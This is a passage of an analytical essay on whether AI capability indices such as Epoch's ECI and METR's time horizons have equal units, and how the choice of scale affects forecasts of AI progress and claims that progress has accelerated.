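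The two versions tie because their errors are larger than the difference between the curves. Both typically miss a hidden score by about ten percentage points, while the closest straight line stays within about six points of the logistic curve. Benchmark data can support one spacing over another only if that spacing predicts the scores better, so when two curves predict them equally well, the difference in spacing comes from the choice of curve.

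Better data could show which curve fits best, as it did in chess. Elo ratings were originally based on a normal distribution of performances, which predicted fewer upsets than occurred. The logistic curve, which has fatter tails, predicted upsets better and replaced it. Lewis cites this case but thinks the tails of AI benchmarks are too noisy to help much in choosing a curve. A model that guesses on four-option questions scores 25% without knowing anything, and mistakes in the answer key can keep a perfect model below 100%. Both problems occur near the ends of the range, where the rival curves differ most.

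The choice of curve matters less in practice than you would expect from the table, because the index has many benchmarks. A model at 95% on an easy test may be at 50% on a harder one, where the choice hardly matters. Lewis therefore expects most reasonable curves to give the same broad picture but to differ in the details, such as the size of the gap between Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1 relative to the gap between o3 and o3-pro. Having many benchmarks helps least at the frontier, where there may be few tests of the right difficulty. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores on them are still on the flat lower part of the curve.

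### What every benchmark must have in common

In the essay *General capability*, Lewis also objects to the ECI's assumption that all benchmarks follow the same curve, differing only in difficulty and slope. This objection is more basic than one about which curve to use. Lewis doubts the assumption in principle, and sees only approximate S-curves in practice.

Without the assumption, the spacing disappears entirely. Suppose each benchmark *b* has its own rising curve $g_b$, of any shape, so that model *m* is expected to score $g_b(C_m)$. Now replace every capability by $f(C_m)$, where *f* is any monotone rescaling, and replace every curve by $g_b(f^{-1}(x))$. The expected scores are

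$$g_b\big(f^{-1}(f(C_m))\big) = g_b(C_m)$$

which are exactly what they were before. No set of benchmark results, however large, could then distinguish the old spacing from the new one. Psychologists have a method for this situation, called Mokken scaling, and what it delivers is an ordering. This is why Lewis can say both that the choice of link function is a fairly minor matter and that everything depends on the link function. Swapping one common shape for another moves the marks on the ruler a little, while dropping the common shape removes them.

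However, some of the assumption's predictions can be tested without measuring capability. If two benchmarks follow logistic curves, the log-odds of a model's score on one must be a linear function of its log-odds on the other. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult on the ECI, but ARC-AGI's slope is about 2.6 times as steep, so a model's log-odds on ARC-AGI should be about 2.6 times its log-odds on WeirdML, for weak and strong models alike. Plotting one set of log-odds against the other would show whether the points fall on a straight line. If many pairs of benchmarks gave straight lines on these axes, and clearly didn't on others, that would be real evidence for the ECI's spacing.

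The published evidence is only a loose version of this test. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues report that the index predicts the scores with an average R² of 0.81. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, fitted a similar one-dimensional scale to the log-odds of Artificial Analysis's benchmark results and found a median correlation of 0.88 between fitted and observed scores. A single scale clearly captures a great deal, but these figures are weaker evidence for any particular spacing along it, because the clipped line would probably have fit the scores about as well.

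Perfect agreement would still leave a question open. If every benchmark had the same slope, an extra unit of capability would multiply a model's odds of a correct answer by the same factor on every test, and psychologists would call the result a Rasch scale. The ECI falls short of this, because its benchmarks have different slopes. Even on a Rasch scale with a slope of 1, the odds can be written in two ways:

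$$\frac{s}{1-s} = e^{\,C_m - D_b} = \frac{e^{\,C_m}}{e^{\,D_b}}$$

The predictions are the same whether we call $C_m$ the capability and say that equal differences matter, or call $e^{C_m}$ the capability and say that equal ratios matter. One reader made this point in a comment on the essay, arguing that the ECI and time horizons express one quantity in different units. Lewis largely agrees, but takes this as a reason to doubt that either axis shows how fast capability is really growing.

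Lewis's remaining objection is that the odds of answering mathematics questions correctly are not the same as mathematical ability, even though one can define equal steps in those odds. If one student gets six answers out of ten and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, but we wouldn't conclude that they are 50% better. Test scores can rank students correctly even if they track ability only loosely, but they must track it very closely before we can use the gaps between scores to compare gaps in ability.

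### Tests designed around current models

The set of benchmarks in an index can change. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated. Whether a benchmark is unsaturated depends on how well current models do on it, so the choice of benchmarks depends partly on the models being measured.

The problem is easiest to see on a scale that only ranks models, where a jump in rank can reflect the release schedule rather than faster progress. Lewis imagines that Anthropic holds one model far stronger than anything released. If the company releases only that model, the top rank rises by one. If it first releases a hundred small steps towards the same model, the rank rises by a hundred, although the final capability and the date are the same.

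Benchmarks can change in how finely they discriminate between models. If progress slows while new tests separate models that differ by less and less, test scores could keep rising by large amounts even though the underlying gains have shrunk. The slope $\alpha_b$ is meant to correct for this by taking a higher value for the new, steeper tests. But the correction works only if steep and shallow tests follow the same curve, which is again the assumption in doubt. Lewis suspects that something like this contributed to the faster trend since 2024.

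The mix of skills tested can also change. If most of the hard tests are coding tests, a model that is especially good at coding will rise up the general scale partly because the top of the scale mostly measures coding. The scale also depends on how the tests are divided. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in the fit, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

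Educational testers have faced the same problem when placing children of different ages on one scale. Children's progress seems to speed up or slow down as they go through school, depending on the method used to link the tests, and there is little basis for deciding which method is right. Lewis adds that the ECI is built from far less data. It covers about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, and most of the models have been tested on only a minority of the benchmarks. A human ability test may draw on hundreds of questions, each answered by thousands of people.

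### How close the index is to a ranking

Lewis concedes that ECI values have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks against release dates looks much like a chart of the ECI. This is reassuring in one respect, because a chart that looks much the same after all the spacing between scores is discarded will also look much the same after a modest change of link function.

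A correlation of 0.97 between an index and its own ranks is very little evidence that the units are equal. An invented index with a large number of models would have the same correlation if each step between neighbouring models were three times as long in the top half of the ranking as in the bottom half. Someone comparing rates of progress would reach very different conclusions if the steps tripled like this than if they were equal.

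The correlation of 0.97 between ECI values and ranks means that ranks leave about 6% of the variation in ECI values unexplained. Capability leaves 15% of the variation in log time horizons unexplained (R² = 0.85), so the scatter in that relation is larger than the whole difference between the ECI and a simple ranking. The relation would have to be much tighter to show that the ECI's spacing predicts time horizons better than some moderately warped version of it.

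People's impressions of particular models are another possible check, since Epoch claims that equal jumps should in theory be equally impressive. When Ho and colleagues included data from before 2023, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The later jump was about 1.6 times as large as the earlier one, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump less surprising, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis answers that the intervals result from the modelling assumptions and were never guaranteed to match people's impressions. Three models are too few to decide between these explanations, but the only such comparison the paper reports is evidence against equal impressiveness. The mismatch is larger in minutes, since by Lewis's reckoning the jump in time horizon from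 GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times the one before it.

### What happens to the gaps when an index is revised

If index points were a settled unit, a revision would change at most the zero and the size of the step. This can be checked on the Artificial Analysis index, which has been revised often. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed the index from archived web pages because they needed a consistent measure of capability for a study of how fast AI models lose their market value. They found three named versions since 2024 and at least five further re-basings under an unchanged name, in September and October 2025 and in February, July and October 2026. When they compared the same models before and after a re-basing, the median ratio of new score to old was between 0.56 and 0.88. In the most severe case, at least half the models kept no more than 56% of their old score, though the models themselves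 had not changed.

A median ratio does not show whether the gaps changed. Each hypothetical revision below starts from three models with scores of 20, 40 and 60 and has a median ratio of 0.56.

| Revision | New scores | Ratio of new to old | Lower gap and upper gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply every score by 0.56 | 11.2, 22.4, 33.6 | 0.56, 0.56, 0.56 | 11.2 and 11.2 |
| Subtract 17.6 from every score | 2.4, 22.4, 42.4 | 0.12, 0.56, 0.71 | 20 and 20 |
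| Add harder tests that hurt weaker models most | 8, 22.4, 42 | 0.40, 0.56, 0.70 | 14.4 and 19.6 |

Multiplying or subtracting leaves the two gaps equal, because each is a linear rescaling that changes only the unit or the zero. In the last row, the order is the same, but the upper gap is now 36% larger than the lower one. Plotting the new scores against the old shows which kind of change a revision made. If the points lie on a straight line, the revision changed only the zero and the unit. If they curve or scatter, it changed the spacing.

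Replacing tests, as Artificial Analysis does, will usually produce something like the last row, because a new test rarely lowers all models' scores in the same proportion. Zhang and colleagues did not use the published index for their main results, but as a check they joined its versions into one series by assuming that each re-basing multiplied every score by a common factor. This series had a rank correlation of 0.99 with their main measure, a scale they had fitted to the individual benchmarks. That is good evidence that the order of the models survives the revisions, but it does not test whether the gaps do.

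A model's ECI score can also shift slightly when no new results for it have arrived, because Epoch AI fits all the data jointly. One comparison in the original paper suggests that such shifts can leave the relative spacing of models almost unchanged. Adding about 100 older benchmark results lowered GPT-5's score from 2.65 to 2.61 and raised GPT-4's from 1.60 to 1.62. Yet o1 stayed 65% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5, o3 stayed at 87%, and GPT-4.5 went from 47% to 46%. In this part of the scale, the extra data changed little besides the zero and the unit. However, both fits used the logistic curve, so the comparison shows that the curve's spacing is stable but doesn't show that it is correct. The same limitation applies to an experiment in which Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and found a median rate of progress of 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main fit.

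### The comparison with thermometers

A defender of the indices can reply that thermometry could never have started under this standard. Early investigators could not have proved that mercury expands by equal amounts for equal increases in heat without a thermometer they already trusted. Lewis notes that scales based on mercury and alcohol systematically disagree, and that mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people want to measure, much as benchmarks fail to distinguish between very weak models or between very strong ones. The philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* how thermometers became reliable through a long back-and-forth between theory and measurement. People used imperfect thermometers to find regularities, then used those regularities to build better thermometers.

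On this view, people can use the ECI before anyone has shown that its units are equal. It predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks do, and that regularity is useful even if a later theory replaces the scale. AI is even easier to study than human intelligence in some ways, because models don't get tired and researchers can reset them, repeat an experiment exactly, and remove parts of a system to see what changes. The laws connecting training compute to prediction error are regular enough that Lewis wonders whether a measure of effective compute might one day play the role that the idealised heat engine played in thermodynamics.

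Lewis nevertheless doubts that AI is in the same position, for several reasons. People roughly agree about what is hot or cold, but disagree widely about how capable AI is. Thermometers had freezing and boiling points, while AI measures have very few reference points that don't depend on benchmarks. AI tests also change along with the models. Finally, the work on temperature took a long time, and many people think there won't be that much time for AI.

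The most serious difference from early thermometry is that the AI measures disagree far more. Mercury and alcohol both expand almost in proportion to temperature, so the early scales differed only by small corrections. The ECI rises in a straight line over time, while the time horizon multiplies by 7.6 every year. An investigator with two liquids could average them or treat either as a first approximation to the truth, but there is no sensible average of a straight line and an exponential curve. We would need evidence from outside both scales to determine which is closer to the truth.

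Even temperature may be a less clear example of equal units than it seems. Another comment on the essay points out that, even with an agreed kelvin scale, one can ask whether a degree near absolute zero is the same step as a degree at room temperature, because it is far harder to achieve for anyone cooling a quantum computer. The commenter advises starting with the outcome one needs to predict, building a model from the available measurements, and continuing to check where it fails. A different commenter told Lewis that practically everyone who works on these metrics already agrees with the essay's argument. If so, the people who build the indices may understand a point differently from the people who quote them.

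## What happens when forecasts extend an index in a straight line?

Arguments about the growth of machine intelligence relied on units of intelligence before AI capability indices existed. David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, argued that AI could improve itself far beyond human level if increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers recognized that intelligence might have no single measure, so he restated the argument for any mental capacity that amplifies itself in this way. This version doesn't require a definition of intelligence, but it still requires a ratio scale, because "proportionate" has no meaning without one. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked in economic terms how much further ability an AI gains by investing its ability in improving itself.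 Whether those returns grow or diminish also depends on the units used to measure ability.

Suppose each generation of AI designs a successor that scores 10% higher, so the gains in score keep growing. If we take the logarithm of the score, every generation gains the same amount. If we use 1 − 1/score, the gains shrink towards zero. The systems are the same in all three cases, and we can tell from their order only that each is better than the last and whether any passes a level specified in advance, such as that of the best human programmer. Forecasters now have actual scores, but they still have to choose a scale when they extend them into the future.

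### A forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues extended the frontier of their index at 0.55 units a year (95% interval: 0.45 to 0.67) and projected a score of about 4.4 by October 2028. GPT-5-high, released in August 2025, scored 2.65, and adding 38 months of growth at that rate (1.74 units) gives 4.39. They described the projected gain as roughly three jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Since it is hard to say what a system three such jumps ahead could do, they also converted the score to a time horizon and got 17 weeks (95% interval: 2.6 to 30 weeks).

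These are calendar weeks, as the ends of the interval show. Three years of growth at the lowest and highest rates give scores of 4.00 and 4.66, and the paper's conversion formula turns these into

$$e^{3.69 \times 4.00 - 4.58} \approx 26{,}400 \text{ minutes} \approx 2.6 \text{ calendar weeks}$$

$$e^{3.69 \times 4.66 - 4.58} \approx 301{,}000 \text{ minutes} \approx 30 \text{ calendar weeks}$$

In 40-hour working weeks, the same interval would run from 11 to 126. METR's task lengths are hours of human work, so a task of 17 calendar weeks, at 168 hours each, would take someone working 40 hours a week about 71 weeks.

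The central figure of 17 weeks is harder to reproduce. The paper's own formula converts its score of 4.4 to about 11 calendar weeks, or 48 working weeks, and three years of growth at 0.55 units would give only 8 calendar weeks. A result of 17 would require a score of about 4.5. The discrepancy is small compared with the other uncertainties.

The conversion adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. The interval's ends correspond to the slowest and fastest plausible growth of the index, with the formula held fixed. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to models that could handle tasks of a few hours at most, but the forecast applies it to tasks of nearly 2,000 hours. If the slope of 3.69 were 10% lower for every score above GPT-5's, the forecast would fall by almost half.

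Someone who took minutes as the equal steps could draw a different straight line through the same two models. Under the formula, GPT-4 had a time horizon of 3.8 minutes in March 2023 and GPT-5 had one of 181 minutes in August 2025, a gain of 6.1 minutes a month. Another 38 months at that pace gives

$$181 + 38 \times 6.1 \approx 413 \text{ minutes} \approx 6.9 \text{ hours}$$

by October 2028. The two lines agree exactly on GPT-5 and differ by a factor of about 270 three years later. In index units, the second line would put the frontier at 2.87 in October 2028, so a straight line in minutes implies that progress on the index has almost stopped.

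### Later models as a test

The table starts both lines at GPT-5's converted score and compares them with the time horizons of later models.

| Date | Measured time horizon | Straight line in index units | Straight line in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: 4.9 hours | 5.0 hours | 3.3 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6: 12 hours | 8.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra: about 40 hours | 38 hours | 4.5 hours |
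| October 2028 | | about 1,900 hours | 6.9 hours |

Opus 4.6 was already above the level that the line in minutes reaches in October 2028. Its 95% interval was very wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the low end is above the 3.6 hours that this line gives for February 2026. The last measurement is rougher, because the news article it comes from, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), gives the time horizon only as about a working week, and because METR had by then moved to a new set of tasks. Even so, the straight line in index units has done very well so far.

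This success is evidence about the shape of the curve but does not show that index units are equal. The matching exponential curve in minutes makes every prediction in the third column, so it passes the same test. The measurements are therefore strong evidence against linear growth in minutes, but not against using the minute as a unit of capability.

Forecasters who use a logarithmic axis still have to choose a slope. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Extending the trend from Opus 4.5's time horizon to the end of 2026 gives about 18 hours with a doubling time of 210 days and about 38 hours with one of 135 days.

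Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast of this kind in January 2026. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent, faster trend continued, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The November report of a working week puts the frontier at about her 80th percentile with a month left in the year.

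A forecast can also be right about METR's tasks and wrong about other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant factor of 33 would only delay the forecast by about 20 months at the paper's rate. But Naam found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. In that case, horizons on messy research work grow more slowly than horizons on benchmark tasks, and no fixed correction will repair the forecast.

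### Does each doubling get easier?

Some forecasters think that even an exponential curve is too slow. The timelines forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the one before. Growth of this kind is called superexponential, and it has a striking property. If the first doubling takes *T* months and every later one takes a fraction *q* of the time of its predecessor, then all the doublings together take

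$$T + qT + q^2T + \dots = \frac{T}{1-q}$$

months. With a first doubling of four months and each later one 10% shorter, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). The date at which the curve shoots up depends on *T* and *q*, and hardly at all on what AI can do today, because the starting time horizon does not appear in the formula. A time horizon that starts at four seconds reaches infinity on the same day as one that starts at four hours. The blogger also objected that the curve matched the historical record poorly when extended backwards.

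The forecasters gave two reasons for expecting doubling times to shrink. First, a person who can carry out a month-long project seems to need few new skills to carry out a two-month one, whereas going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require learning to plan. Second, an AI able to do everything people can do would not start to fail at any task length, so its time horizon would be infinite. If such an AI will exist one day, the curve has to reach infinity in a finite time, which an exponential curve never does. The second argument is stronger than it may look, but it gives little indication of when the curve should start to bend, since the trend could remain exponential until tasks are several years long.

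"Each doubling is easier" is an assumption about how difficulty is spaced along the range of task lengths. Let *a*(*t*) be an AI's ability at time *t*, and let *f* give the difficulty of a task from the logarithm of its length. The time horizon *h* is the length at which the two are equal, so

$$a(t) = f(\log_2 h) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{doublings per year} = \frac{a'(t)}{f'(\log_2 h)}$$

The doublings come faster if ability grows faster (*a*′ rises) or if each doubling adds less difficulty (*f*′ falls). If ability grows steadily and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, then each doubling also adds 10% less difficulty than the last. All future doublings together would then add only ten times as much difficulty as the next one, so a task of infinite length would have finite difficulty.

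Rescaling ability and difficulty multiplies *a*′ and *f*′ by the same factor, so the predicted time horizon stays the same but the explanation changes. If we define difficulty as the logarithm of task length, every doubling is equally hard, and a superexponential curve must come from AI improving faster and faster. On another scale, the same curve comes from AI improving steadily while the doublings get easier. We can't use a record of time horizons and dates to tell which account is right. The choice still matters for a forecast, because forecasters extend the curve by deciding whether the rate of improvement or the difficulty of each doubling will stay constant.

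Nguyen and Fithian estimated *f* from METR's data by fitting a flexible curve that could only go up, rather than assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of task length. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the time horizon by ten. Both versions of their curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line on all twelve scores, though most of the improvement came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. These estimates measure difficulty by the log-odds of success, so they depend on the logistic curve's assumption about equal steps.

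On this evidence, some doublings are easier than others, but the easy ones are in the middle of the range. The superexponential forecasts require doublings to get steadily easier as tasks get longer, and the data don't show that. The longest tasks also take about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian point out that there is no prior reason to expect the nearly straight relationship to continue for longer tasks, and that the curve could become unusually flat or steep.

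They also found that, after a linear rescaling and conversion to minutes, their model's ability scores match METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The scores match METR's figures more closely than the model's own time horizons do. METR's chart may therefore show steady growth in ability, expressed in hours. If so, extending its straight line mainly forecasts ability, and converting that forecast into the length of tasks that AI can complete in 2028 requires a guess about how hard 1,000-hour tasks are.

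The guess about whether doublings get easier or harder makes a large difference to the forecast. Suppose the frontier time horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and the next doubling takes 3.6 months, the rate Faisal reports. The table shows the time horizon 23 months later, in October 2028, if ability grows steadily and each doubling is as hard as the last, 10% easier or 10% harder. A working year is 2,000 hours.

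| Difficulty of each further doubling | Time horizon in October 2028 | In working years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% harder than the last | 1,450 hours | 0.7 |
| The same | 3,400 hours | 1.7 |
| 10% easier than the last | 32,500 hours | 16 |

Past releases can't rule out any of these rows, because all three have the same starting point and no existing task is long enough to show how they differ.

Errors in the human completion times can also bend the curve. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty about these times through METR's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error of plausible size would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This is expected because multiplying all task lengths by a constant leaves the number of doublings unchanged. An error that grows or shrinks with task length, however, can change the doubling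 time. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and time horizons have been growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

Early checks on the superexponential curve were unfavourable. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) posted METR's results for GPT-5, which showed a time horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success. A reader replied that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of that year, and doubted that any model would reach it by then. In early 2026, a private blog, *AGI Progress Journal*, fitted an accelerating curve with a doubling time of 77 days and falling, and predicted a time horizon of 60 hours for July. The time horizon of a working week reported in November suggests that this curve rose too fast, though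 it was closer than a straight line in minutes would have been.

The AI Futures Model, a later forecasting model from the group behind *AI 2027*, lets users set how much the difficulty changes from one doubling to the next. This is an improvement because readers can see how much of the result depends on that setting. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of METR's researchers has published a simplified version of the model.

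Doublings could also get faster without getting easier, because AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this effect inside one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main estimate as a rough doubling of the rate of progress since October 2025 and places this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Naam considers the *AI 2027* forecast far too fast, but he is looking at the length of real tasks that AI completes inside companies, while Mowshowitz is looking at the pace of AI research. A benchmark's time horizon is a poor proxy for either.

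### One update against all earlier progress

The strongest objection to treating time horizons themselves as capability is Lewis's comparison, described in the previous section, of the gain from Opus 4.5 (293 minutes) to Opus 4.6 (719 minutes) with all the progress before it. Corrections for the narrow range of METR's tasks don't answer this objection if they only multiply every time horizon by a constant or subtract a fixed amount, because linear rescalings don't change the comparison.

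The numbers are uncertain. At the lower end of its interval, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 318 minutes, only 25 more than its predecessor. On the 80% time horizon, Lewis puts the step at about 40% of everything before it. But the argument doesn't depend on these two models, because whenever a quantity keeps doubling, each doubling adds as much as everything that came before. People accept this in Moore's law, where the quantity is a number of transistors. So the example can't prove that capability isn't linear in time. It does show what one has to accept to say that it is, and most people who quote the chart probably wouldn't accept it.

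One reply is that labour is priced by time. An employer who pays by the hour might reasonably value an AI that completes eight-hour tasks twice as much as one that completes four-hour tasks, whatever we think about its intelligence. Lewis takes this seriously but doubts that the time horizon measures economic value well. An AI that can do an eight-hour task can't necessarily do a day's work, and METR's studies of software engineers found changes in speed of only about −20% to +20% while time horizons rose from one hour to about five. The reply also shifts the question from how capable a system is to what its work is worth, which we can measure directly in money.

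How much of the way remains depends on whether progress is measured in hours or doublings. *AGI Progress Journal* credited Opus 4.6 with a time horizon of 14.5 hours and described it as "24% of the way" to the 60 hours it associated with a superhuman coder. That is correct in hours, but in doublings from GPT-4's four minutes, Opus 4.6 had covered 79% of the distance. If the doubling time stays steady, the 79% figure better indicates when a model will reach 60 hours, and someone who read 24% as the share of the time or effort required would greatly overestimate the wait.

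### From index points to months to hours

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) chains several of these conversions together. Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, the AECI, which adds unpublished benchmarks. On that scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 in February 2026 and Claude Mythos Preview about 161 in April. With a break in the trend at Opus 4.6, Anthropic's fitted slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28 times. The article turns this into a time horizon as follows:

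$$2 \text{ months} \times 4.28 \approx 8.6 \text{ months of earlier progress}$$

$$8.6 \text{ months} \div 3 \text{ months per doubling} \approx 2.86 \text{ doublings}$$

$$12 \text{ hours} \times 2^{2.86} \approx 87 \text{ hours}$$

The article then considers an unlikely but possible case in which the time horizon continues to double every month. After seven more doublings, it would be 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

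Even if one accepts the scale, the result depends on which figures one uses. The scores, read from a graph, differ by 8 points. At 15.7 points a year, that is about six months of progress (the article gives the same figure), which would give 49 hours instead of 87. Epoch observed that 5 ECI points went with about one doubling. If AECI points are the same size as ECI points, that would give 36 hours.

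The first step, converting points to months, is the one that depends on spacing, because it assumes that a point above 153 represents as much progress as a point below it. If the scale above 153 were stretched so that every point there counted double, the earlier scores, the order of the scores, and the straight trend up to Opus 4.6 would all stay the same. But the jump would become 16 points, or a year of progress, and the same calculations would give 203 hours. If the upper part were instead compressed by half, they would give 24 hours. A lead ahead of trend therefore depends on the scale in a way that a lag does not. Scores from earlier Claude models couldn't establish how many points make a doubling above 153, since none of those models had scored that high.

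Early measurements of time horizons suggest that the higher estimates were too high. At one doubling a month from April 7, the seventh doubling falls in early November, when the reported frontier was about one working week, so the hypothetical case was too high by a factor of nearly 280. The 87 hours estimated for Mythos Preview is also about twice the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra seven months later. The article had described the jump as a likely outlier and noted that the next model, Opus 4.7, was back on the earlier trend.

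Its figures for the AI Futures Model show how such a conversion affects a headline date. The model's forecast date for an AI able to automate all AI research was about February 2027 with a doubling time of one month, and August 2027 with a doubling time of two months.

People also use straight-line trends to convert small index gaps into time. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) commented on the AECI graph in METR's assessment and used a trend of 29 points a year to equate a gap of 1.6 to 1.7 points between related models with three weeks of AI progress. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, the same gap would be five and a half weeks. dprkay also redrew the graph without trend lines, with public models only and with Opus models only, to see how much the impression of a trend depended on the drawn line.

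## Does the finding that AI progress has accelerated depend on the scale?

The best-known claim that AI progress has sped up compares two rates of increase on an index, so it assumes that the index's units are equal steps. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by about 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and then by about 15.5 points a year until December 2025, which is 1.85 times as fast. Rescaling the index could turn this acceleration into steady progress or even a slowdown while keeping every model in the same order. How much that matters depends on how strongly the data support a change of trend on the ECI's own scale, and on how strange a rescaling would have to be to remove it.

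For this analysis, Epoch extended the index back to December 2021 and fitted two joined straight lines to the 17 models that had led it. Of the 5,000 dates Epoch tried for the join, 8 April 2024 fitted best. Two lines fitted better than one even after a penalty for the extra parameters, with a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning that the data favoured two lines by nearly six to one. When Epoch resampled the data 2,000 times, two lines remained the better fit in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the penalty. But the 90% intervals are wide, running from 1.3 to 3.1 for the slope ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the join.

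The earlier slope is based on only six of the 17 leaders, because the rest came out after the break. Four of those six date from before 2023, and Epoch AI warns that its estimates for that period are highly uncertain. Excluding the pre-2023 models doesn't change Epoch's conclusions much, but it leaves only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus before the break. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no later model has led for much more than three months. This contrast holds under any monotone rescaling because it depends only on the models' order and release dates. It can't replace a slope, however, because the lead also changes more often when more companies release more models.

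Ho and colleagues found a similar change on the paper's version of the index, from 0.352 units a year before April 2024 to 0.689 afterwards, a ratio of 1.95. They had designed their method to detect future accelerations. It fits two joined lines to the frontier and flags an acceleration if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulations where progress doubled in speed, the method detected the change within two or three months under moderate noise. But it also flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and this rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

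An alarm with a 38% false-positive rate can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 1/0.38, or about 2.6. The ratio in the historical data was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2 that triggers the alarm, and it fell to about 1.7 when Ho and colleagues included models from before 2023. They call the method ad hoc and recommend combining it with other evidence.

### Four measures and eight curves

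The most thorough evidence comes from Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which examined four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early part of the record, measured its errors on later data, then added one observation and repeated the process. Epoch judged the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months.

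Epoch also prepared the data in four ways. One version used only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A third used the best score available on each day. The fourth used straight lines between successive record-setting models, so that a burst of small releases wouldn't look like faster progress. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions.

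Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, and WeirdML showed none. Two separate lines fit those three best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. They started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models. Several upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. Splitting the models into these two groups also benefits from hindsight, because nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have drawn the line for reasoning models.

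The time horizons entered this comparison as logarithms, because that made their growth approximately linear. On that scale, a straight line

$$\ln h = a + bt$$

already means exponential growth in minutes. When Epoch fits an "exponential" curve to the logarithms, it is testing

$$\ln h = a + b\,e^{ct}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad h = e^{a}\exp\!\big(b\,e^{ct}\big)$$

which is double-exponential growth, with the growth rate itself increasing exponentially. Acceleration in this study therefore means that time horizons grew faster than exponentially. If Epoch had used minutes instead, even METR's original trend, with a constant doubling time of seven months, would have counted as acceleration.

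Testing the trend curves on later data is a good safeguard against chance results, but it can't validate the scale, because applying the same nonlinear transformation to the scores and the curves leaves the predictions unchanged. All four measures also use a logistic curve to convert success rates into ability, so their agreement isn't evidence that this curve spaces ability levels correctly.

### How far the scale would have to bend

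A ratio of 1.95 would disappear only if a unit gained after the break counted, on average, for about half as much as a unit gained before it. The later unit would have to count for 77% as much at the low end of Epoch's interval for the ECI (a ratio of 1.3) and 32% as much at the high end (a ratio of 3.1).

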